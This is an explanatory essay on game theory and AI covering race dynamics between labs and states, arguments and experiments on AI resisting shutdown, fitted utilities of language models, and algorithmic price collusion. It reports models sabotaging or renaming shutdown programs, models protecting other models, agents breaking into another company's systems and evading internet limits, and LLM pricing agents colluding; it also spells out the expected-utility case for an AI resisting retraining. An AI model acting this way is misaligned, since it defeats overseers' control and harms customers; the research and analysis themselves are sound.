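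| Teams | Enmity | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| **5** | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| **2** | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| **5** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Armstrong and his colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research where cutting corners brings little advantage. They also found that more information can make disaster more likely. For the two teams in the first row, the chance rises to 67 percent if they learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

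### One race, two games

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a Prisoner's Dilemma. People who want their own country to race often describe it this way. AGI is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

A small change in the assumptions can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. Suppose two countries can each race or pace themselves. If they make the same choice, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 2. But each country that races has some chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

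| | 10% risk from each racer | 40% risk from each racer |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pace** | 6 each | 6 each |
| **One races** | 8.1 for the racer, 1.8 for the other | 5.4 for the racer, 1.2 for the other |
| **Both race** | 4.9 each | 2.2 each |

If the risk from each racer is 10 percent, racing is better whatever the other country does, so the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 40 percent, a country does better by pacing itself only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above about 62 percent. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Ana and Ben's bank run has the same structure. Above 67 percent, pacing is better whatever the other country does.

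The right advice therefore depends on which game the countries are playing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance is useless because a country that is certain its rival will pace itself still gains 2.1 by racing, so a treaty needs penalties larger than 2.1. In the Stag Hunt, inspectors who only report the truth may be enough. Advising a government to race is sound in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt it may cause the race that the adviser expects.

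The game the leaders are playing depends partly on what they believe. If scientists convince both governments that the risk is 40 percent rather than 10, they change the game without a treaty. If they convince only one government, the other will race, and the convinced government will race too because it expects the other to.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion because in its model the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation. This would be reasonable if a country believed its rival would build the dangerous system anyway, so that its own restraint made nobody safer. In the table, the catastrophe doesn't cancel out because each racer adds to the risk.

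*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a laggard. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W measures how much winning matters. The safety level is 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 under racing. Suppose these are the chances of avoiding a disaster that leaves both countries with 0, and that a country that races while the other pauses is sure to win. If the two are evenly matched, each prefers a joint moratorium to racing alone as long as W is below 0.3. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time under a moratorium, the leader prefers the moratorium when W is below 0.56, but the laggard prefers it only when W is below 0.21. A negotiator should therefore offer the laggard a share of the benefits, which lowers W.

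These examples allow only one decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. They found three similar ranges of risk: at low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk pacing remains one but racing does not. Faster safety research favours pacing but never guarantees it.

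Their model also shows why an early pause can be shorter than a late one. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that is ahead by one year of full-speed work must pause for two years before safety research catches up. The firm's existing systems remain dangerous during that time.

Contrary to Armstrong and his colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so knowing about a rival can tempt them to cut corners but can't help them enforce restraint. Companies that can observe and respond to each other for years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, so its case for openness is more convincing.

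### Talking and threatening

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Such talk can make governments feel insecure, discourage cooperation and encourage them to cut corners. Around 1960, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" and called for more missiles, although the Soviet Union was behind.

The argument is strong if the game is a Stag Hunt, where talk of a race could push a government's confidence that its rival will cooperate below the 62 percent it needs to cooperate itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the talk would make little difference, because both sides would race anyway. People may not see which game they are in. A 2013 Stanford Graduate School of Business interview with the researcher Nir Halevy describes a study in which at least 70 percent of people saw every conflict as one of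 four games, including these two.

*Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A government that races because it distrusts its rival can therefore make that distrust more justified.

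Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it already described the position of the leading powers.

The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs without requiring trust. In the 10 percent column of the table, suppose sabotage leaves a lone racer with 2 and prevents the disaster. If the chance of sabotage is above about 34 percent, the expected payoff from racing alone is less than the 6 from pacing together, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt.

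But the rival has to notice the project in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this is the plan's main weakness, because progress in AI is much harder to observe than missiles. A state might miss a breakthrough in software, or attack a country that was keeping to the agreement, just as Ostrom's officials fined innocent herders. A mistaken attack is far more serious than a mistaken fine, because bombing a data centre could start a war.

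### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier", or slow development of the most capable AI so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

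These statements fit a Stag Hunt, in which everybody prefers joint restraint, but they also fit a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company wants its rivals to slow down and has reason to say so. Aumann found the same problem with Ana's promise to wait. Some critics offer a conflict theory, in which government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

Actions are better evidence. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access. If the only danger were shared and the race were a pure Prisoner's Dilemma, no company would pause alone.

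However, OpenAI also had reasons that didn't depend on its rivals. Another accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this kind of danger by having developers who skip safety procedures bear the risk themselves. At a disaster risk of 10 percent in the table, a private cost above 2.1 would be enough to make a country pace itself if its rival does too. The pauses therefore support making companies pay for the harm they cause, but don't show that the companies trust one another.

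*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons companies race: they value early profits more than later ones, they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and they want to beat their rivals. Making companies pay for harm addresses the second reason, while sharing the benefits addresses the third. The paper applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force.

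In a Stag Hunt, such an agreement could work if the auditors give each company good reason to believe the others are complying. Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A company that speeds up because it fears a rival's secret progress should slow down when the evaluators find none. The agreement needs penalties if the company still speeds up after that.

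## Explaining what an AI system does

Suppose an outside evaluator sees an AI system disable the program that was about to switch it off. The system may value its own survival, it may be trying to finish a task, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. The evaluator needs to know which, because the cause affects how the system will behave in the next test and how to fix it. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable AI to resist being switched off or changed, whatever its makers intended. Their argument starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms.

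### From consistent choices to resistance

The argument has five steps:

1. People train AI systems to get results, so capable systems will have goals.
2. A system whose preferences violate the axioms will sometimes pay for things it could have had for free, as in a money pump.
3. Training, competition or the system's own efforts will remove this weakness, until it acts as a VNM agent, which always chooses whatever has the highest expected value on one fixed utility function.
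4. That function will be about the future state of the world.
5. A system that let people change its function would achieve less of what it now values, so it will resist the change.

Suppose an AI system plans deliveries for a chain of bakeries, and its utility is the number of loaves it delivers next year. It expects to deliver 100,000. The owners want to retrain it to save fuel, after which it would deliver only 60,000. If it tries to block the retraining and fails, they will delete it and it will deliver none. If resisting succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is 100,000p loaves, which is higher than that of cooperating when p is above 0.6. A weaker system with the same goal, whose chance of success was below 0.6, would cooperate, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

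The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised the emptiness objection against this argument in 2018. Even a robot that only twitches fits some utility function, so a system could satisfy the axioms without caring about loaves or anything else in the future. The claim that the system's utility function will be about the future needs separate support.

In a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks a mind with no preferences about the future would not be intelligent, because it couldn't carry out a plan. But an intelligent mind might also care about following rules or being honest, and he has seen no good argument that greater intelligence would make it drop these concerns. He accepts that, other things equal, a system that cares only about producing paperclips will produce more of them than one that also wants people to remain in control.

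In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley criticised the use of money pumps, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, and that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid it too. Suppose the delivery system cannot rank a fast route against a cheap one. A trader might get it to swap the fast route for the cheap one, then pay a penny to swap back. The system can prevent this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up.

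Defenders of the argument reply that gaps in preferences can still lead to losses. Suppose the system can give up 1 point of speed for 3 points of cheapness on Monday, and 1 point of cheapness for 3 of speed on Tuesday. If it refuses any swap that makes something worse, it refuses both, although accepting both would leave it 2 points better off on each measure. It could avoid such losses by fixing a rate of exchange between speed and cheapness, which would close the gap. This reply is good where such offers are common, but it gives the system no reason to close every gap. Thornley has proposed leaving one open by training AI systems to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. They would then have no reason to give anything up to delay being shut down.

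### A dispute over Newton

In autumn 2025, members of the online forum LessWrong argued about how far to trust VNM theory in forecasts about AI. One side called it the best available theory of rational agents. They said that Newton's theory of gravity also has flaws, but nobody rejects its predictions because of them. They also argued that game theory and much of microeconomics rest on the VNM theorem, so people should take it seriously if it implies that AI will cause human extinction.

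Critics answered that Newton's theory is extremely accurate in everyday life, and physicists can calculate where it fails. People, states, companies and language models routinely depart from the VNM axioms, and we have no comparable way to predict when they will. Fixed rules, or habits triggered by particular situations, often explain their behaviour better. One critic preferred a comparison with the classical theory of heat radiation, which works at long wavelengths but predicts infinite energy at short ones. Another added that lacking a better theory is not a reason to trust a bad one, and that the forecast of extinction needs other premises as well.

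The theory has had successes, as its defenders say, but some of the clearest, such as its predictions about penalty kicks, concern people with long practice at a game whose payoffs are known. These successes don't help much in predicting what a new kind of system will want.

One critic asked why evolution, which has optimised animals for so long, has not made them VNM agents. Part of the answer must be that thinking costs energy. The critic suggested starting instead from information-theoretic bounded rationality, in which an agent has habits and pays a cost to depart from them. It chooses action a with probability

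P(a) = p₀(a)e^(βU(a)) / Σ p₀(b)e^(βU(b))

Here p₀(a) is how often the agent would take the action out of habit, U(a) is the action's utility, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β is higher when thinking takes less effort. Suppose Ana waits 90 percent of the time out of habit, but withdrawing now has a utility 5 higher than waiting. She withdraws 15 percent of the time if β is 0.1 and 94 percent of the time if β is 1. With no habit either way, the formula becomes the noisy-choice model that predicted play well in thousands of games.

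This model only partly supports the critics, because β rises when computation takes fewer resources, and an agent with a very high β behaves almost exactly like a VNM agent. But for any real system, the model draws attention to the habits that training has produced, which the VNM axioms leave out.

In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon suggests that VNM agency may be one of several patterns that a mind can adopt and get better at. People sometimes calculate expected utilities because they have learned that rational people do. Language models may likewise scheme to protect their goals because the human writing they learn from includes predictions that AI will do so. If so, models trained without such predictions should resist changes to their goals less, whereas they should resist just as much if all capable minds converge on VNM agency.

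Salamon adds that the theory ignores the effort of controlling one's own mind. A company that hires brilliant scientists has to pay extra to make sure they never disrupt its goals. People can also gain friends by adopting values that those friends want them to have. A defender replied that someone can take all this into account and still never fall for a money pump, in which case some utility function describes them. That is true, but the function may then include how they think and whom they want to be like, so it doesn't follow that they would resist changes to their values.

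### Fitting utilities to a language model

Researchers can also test whether existing models have consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the outcomes, and fitted a formula to the answers:

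P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility across answers, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is 1 point better than y on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. If a model chose at random within each pair, its preferences would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets had such a cycle. The largest models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

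Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, as the argument about resistance predicts. But Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

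Consistency alone is weak evidence that a model wants anything. If a program always picked the outcome with the longer description, its choices would never form a cycle either. The researchers therefore examined the numbers a model computes while it processes a description. In larger models, utilities calculated from these numbers with a linear formula predicted the model's preferences almost as well as utilities fitted directly to its choices. This shows that the numbers contain information about utility, but to show that the model uses it to choose, researchers would have to alter the numbers and see whether the choices change.

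### Different tasks, different values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that translating the questions, adding typing errors or relabelling the options made little difference to the utilities. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found less stability when they gave five leading models an opinion survey. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when the options included indifference.

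Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models without a clear preference often choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They treated this as a sign of indifference and averaged the answers from both orderings of the outcomes, which improved the fit. This correction is sensible, but if a model cannot answer that it has almost no preference, a slight preference may still look like a firm one.

Changing the model's task has a larger effect than rephrasing the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But the exchange rate between two outcomes, meaning how many of one the model treats as worth one of the other, varied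 more. For the typical pair, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. A model that treats one life in one region as worth two in another during one task might treat it as worth about five during a different task. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none with the other tasks or with no task.

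These shifts could be changes in the model's own values, but a model writing a video script may instead be choosing what it expects the presenter to say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. Either way, an evaluator cannot assume that exchange rates measured without a task will apply when the model is performing one.

Models also give inconsistent answers when they judge what someone else wants. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a plate, it should also estimate that she would pay $4 to exchange the plate for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models for this kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise their answers.

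Even consistent preferences may not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict 94 percent of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the entries written for high-ranked outcomes with those written for low-ranked ones.

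| Comparison | How often judges preferred the version named first |
|---|---|
| **High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome** | 51% |
| **Plea to do well or no plea** | 77% |
| **"World-class" writer or "skilled" writer** | 61% |
| **Harmful outcome or no outcome** | 41% |

The 51 percent is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, and did when the researchers pleaded with them, but the prospect of outcomes they claimed to prefer did not improve their work. They may not have believed in the sponsor. However, they did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they did not completely ignore the stakes. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose, which suggests that this response came from training rather than from a general ranking of outcomes.

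### Why models blocked their own shutdown

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a program that was about to shut them down. Each model was solving maths problems when it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown program, sometimes even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of a survival drive.

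Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Model complied at once |
|---|---|
| **No advance instruction about shutdown** | 7% |
| **Instruction to comply with any shutdown** | 84% |
| **Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else** | 100% |
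| **Same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced** | 100% |
| **Shutdown only after the task is finished** | 100% |

The researchers counted even harmless delays, such as saving work, as failures to comply, so the low figures do not measure sabotage. The differences between versions still help to explain the behaviour. A model with a strong survival drive should resist most when it is about to be wiped, and should still resist after finishing its task, but Gemini did neither. A model that is unsure whether the task or the shutdown comes first should comply once somebody settles the question, as Gemini did. With the clarified instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model also complied in all 500 runs of each version.

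Calling the remaining problem "ambiguity" may understate it. A pupil who knows he must let the teacher take his pen would not normally hide it, even with an exam to finish. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is consistent with resistance in up to about 0.3 percent of cases, or 3,000 in a million. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its own instructions.

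In the comments, a critic argued that the result fits the original worry about capable AI: the model had a task, worked out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing, and tried to prevent the shutdown. In the critic's view, a clear order overrode this reasoning but did not remove it. One of the researchers replied that they had found only a narrow version of this, tied to the current instructions, and no sign that training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. Palisade's researchers agree that a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour, and say they never claimed that it came from a will to survive.

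The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that the model values survival for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out that the model would seek survival as a means to another goal. To test that, researchers could give a model a lasting goal through training instead of instructions, then see whether it accepts a shutdown that would prevent it from achieving that goal.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

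*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. In 1979, for example, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of his chimpanzee Nim and found that many of the signs that had looked like sentences repeated what the teachers had just signed.

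The same risk arises with recent findings about AI. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned the pattern from human behaviour, might dislike harming other agents, or might feel something like "AI solidarity". These explanations predict different behaviour. For example, if the models would protect a laboratory mouse just as readily, "AI solidarity" would not be an accurate description of why they protect other models.

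However, mental vocabulary can also help researchers find the right test. Researchers who hypothesised that Gemini was trying to finish its maths problems predicted that it would accept a shutdown afterwards, and it did. A description of the network's calculations would not have suggested this experiment. Dietrich and List made the same point about the cat that wants its dinner. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is therefore a good reason to test words such as "wants" and "schemes" against rival explanations, but not to give them up.

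A model's written reasoning can suggest rival explanations too. In a third of the cases where Gemini did not comply and had received no advance instruction about shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. But written reasoning may leave out what drives a model's behaviour, so changing its internal states is a better test. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to the thought that a situation was a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. A similar experiment on shutdown could suppress signals about the unfinished task in some runs and signals about being deleted in others, then compare how often the model complies.

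### Different repairs

If models have stable utilities that guide their behaviour, developers should change those utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tried this by simulating an assembly of American citizens and training a small model to match its answers. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 percent on questions it hadn't seen. But the training and the test used the same kind of forced choice, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that such choices may reveal little about how a model works on other tasks.

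If a model's values depend on its task, developers should test it on the tasks it will be used for. A company that uses a model to write news articles needs to know how it chooses between outcomes when writing them. If models imitate stories about dangerous AI, developers could change the training data.

If conflicting instructions cause the resistance, developers should state which instruction takes priority. This takes little effort and worked well in the shutdown experiment, but someone has to foresee each conflict. If the deeper cause is that a capable system treats shutdown as an obstacle to almost any task, new conflicts will keep appearing, and developers would need a more general solution, such as Thornley's proposal to remove any preference about when shutdown happens.

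An evaluator who doesn't know which explanation is right can still recommend a physical precaution. In some runs, Gemini tried to rename the shutdown program or remove the permission to run it. Engineers can put that program on a separate machine that the model isn't given access to. This would protect against both a confused model and one acting to preserve itself, although a sufficiently capable model might still gain access to the machine.

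## Explaining what groups of AI agents do

A precaution that works for one AI system may fail when several systems respond to one another. Two shops' pricing programs can settle on high prices that neither shop asked for, and a population of language models can become biased toward an option even when no single model is. An observer can describe these systems as colluding or conforming, but the remedy may depend on whether that description is accurate.

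### Programs that learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each of them had charged, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate Q of the total profit that would follow. After each period it updated one of these estimates:

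new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the program earns 0.3 and the best estimate in the next situation is 5.2, the new estimate is 5.04. At first, the programs chose prices at random, then relied more and more on their estimates until they stopped experimenting.

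Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate. Yet after at least hundreds of thousands of periods, they earned on average 85 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make over two competing firms. With four programs, the figure was still 56 percent.

Equilibrium analysis predicted part of this pattern. Firms can sustain high prices in equilibrium only if they remember what their rivals did and care enough about the future, as the two bakeries did. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, the extra profit nearly vanished. When they lowered δ to 0.35, it fell to 16 percent, and rounding prices to the 15 available values could account for up to 12 of those points.

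Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts by forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. After a small forced cut, both programs cut further. The researchers took this as a sign of punishment, because a system that merely returns to its resting point shouldn't first move further away.

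### Punishment or a failure to learn

The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes suspected that prices were high because the programs had failed to learn, since a program that charges 1.80 learns only what 1.80 earns. They let programs built to maximize only immediate profit also calculate what every other price would have earned, and prices fell to the competitive level. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues replied that these programs explored differently from the ones they had studied, and that programs that explore at random do learn to collude. But in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the same team accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design.

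In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then stopped all learning and tested what the programs had learned.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| **Force one program to cut its price** | The rival cut too in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut lost money in 946 |
| **Force one program to raise its price** | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
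| **Match programs from different pairs** | Prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly |
| **Calculate the best plan against the partner** | It would raise a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average |

A return to earlier prices doesn't establish that a pair punishes any departure from the agreed price, though such a rule could explain the response to a price rise. In 914 pairs, prices eventually reached the same point or cycle from all 225 situations, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time. Overshooting isn't conclusive either, because a table that sets the next prices based on the last ones can lead back indirectly.

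The 17.5 percent is the most damaging result for the punishment account. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium and that the rest lost very little by not choosing the best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that calculation as considering one change at a time, in the situations the programs normally reached. A program might still gain from a plan that leads into other situations and stays there, but neither program had tried such plans often enough to discover this.

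The original researchers could object that the new programs trained for a fixed time instead of until their behaviour settled. Five pairs trained under the original stopping rule had a smaller average gain, 10.4 percent, but five pairs is a small sample. On present evidence, the programs deter a brief price cut, but their high prices last mainly because neither program searches for a better plan. The mechanistic explanation, based on tables and the paths between prices, accounts for more of the results than the analogy with a human cartel.

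It is also uncertain how much these programs reveal about real markets. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms use this learning method and notes that enough experimentation removes the effect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices fell from 0.64 to 0.23 on their scale when the programs could choose from 200 prices instead of 15.

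### Language models that fear a price war

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a similar market. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next period.

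Half of the runs used instructions that repeated the importance of profit, and the other half used instructions that reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the profit version, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. A later check with GPT-5.2 also produced high prices.

Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this mattered, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence for a mentalistic explanation than the agent's written reasoning alone, because changing the plan changed the behaviour. But the replacement sentences also advised against large price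 drops or constant undercutting, so the experiment is stronger evidence that written plans guide prices than that anything like fear does.

Language models can also limit competition without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between themselves.

### What the law should look for

Competition law in the United States mostly looks for agreements. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that firms can generally charge high prices legally if they reach them without communicating, and that the algorithmic cases in American courts so far have involved agreements. In one case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. A court could not find such an agreement between two programs that learned separately.

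Looking for intent doesn't solve the problem, since both instructions that Fish and colleagues used would seem innocent to a judge. A regulator could instead hold companies responsible for understanding their software. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

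Another approach to detecting collusion is to look for punishment. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. This definition separates colluding firms from those that charge high prices for other reasons. But a test for punishment would miss some learning programs. *Learning to Charge More* proves that such programs can settle on high prices without any punishment, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad range of algorithms.

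Other economists, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), answer that the high prices hurt customers whatever produces them. That supports a rule about outcomes, but to enforce it a regulator would have to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that firms know better. A petrol station, for example, may charge more because its rent is higher.

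Rules about the algorithms themselves avoid some of this difficulty, but they depend most on explaining the high prices correctly. If high prices come from two programs' shared history, a regulator could make firms retrain their software or change it regularly. Calvano and colleagues found that pairing the programs with new rivals cut the extra profit from 85 to about 20 percent, although it partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If the programs changed prices once a minute, 50,000 periods would take about five weeks. New rivals would probably affect language models less, since these reached high prices within 300 periods, even when the two firms used different pricing agents. It would make more sense to test a language model and its instructions together before a firm uses them.

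### Conventions that no single model prefers

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups in which nobody gains at another's expense. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. In each meeting, both agents chose a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its own last five meetings, and the instructions didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models, a whole population agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

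Game theory explains why such a convention lasts, since an agent that switches letters on its own will stop matching the others. But all ten letters are equally good equilibria, so game theory doesn't predict which one will win or how the group will reach it. A simple model in which agents remember words and keep those that worked reproduces the speed of agreement, without assuming that the agents reason about each other.

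That model treats all letters alike, but the populations agreed on some letters much more often than others. When the choice was between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 51 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By its third meeting, it chose M 56 percent of the time. The bias came from how the agent responded to its history. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M 85 percent of the time. When the letters were swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85 percent of the time, but Llama chose it only 45 percent of the time. Each meeting then gave other agents more experience of M, so a small bias grew until every agent used M. A developer who tested only a single agent's first choice would have missed this bias.

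Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and found that a minority of such agents could sometimes overturn a convention. The share of these agents needed to convert a population ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. By contrast, an agent that knew how common each letter was would switch only if more than half of its partners used the new one.

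Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer two less interesting explanations. The first is that the simulation's code contains a rule favouring the last successful letter, which makes further matches more likely. The second is that the models' training data included descriptions of such games, and the models were reproducing what was in it. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy.

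In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that if every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. When they asked the models whether they faced one partner or a population, the models always answered one partner. Knowledge of the game may well explain why the agents try to match, but it is a much worse explanation of why a small minority can convert one model's population and not another's.

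Familiarity is a bigger problem in games with famous results. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that most models they informally questioned about the ultimatum game said they had based their choices on published research. But language models don't always reproduce known results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments the reply cites, they behaved neither like typical people nor like ideally rational players.

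Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated games with each other and with people. GPT-4 did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest worked well, but badly in a game where two players wanted to meet but preferred different places, and would have done best by taking turns. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so reasoning about the other player helped, although GPT-4 didn't always do it unprompted.

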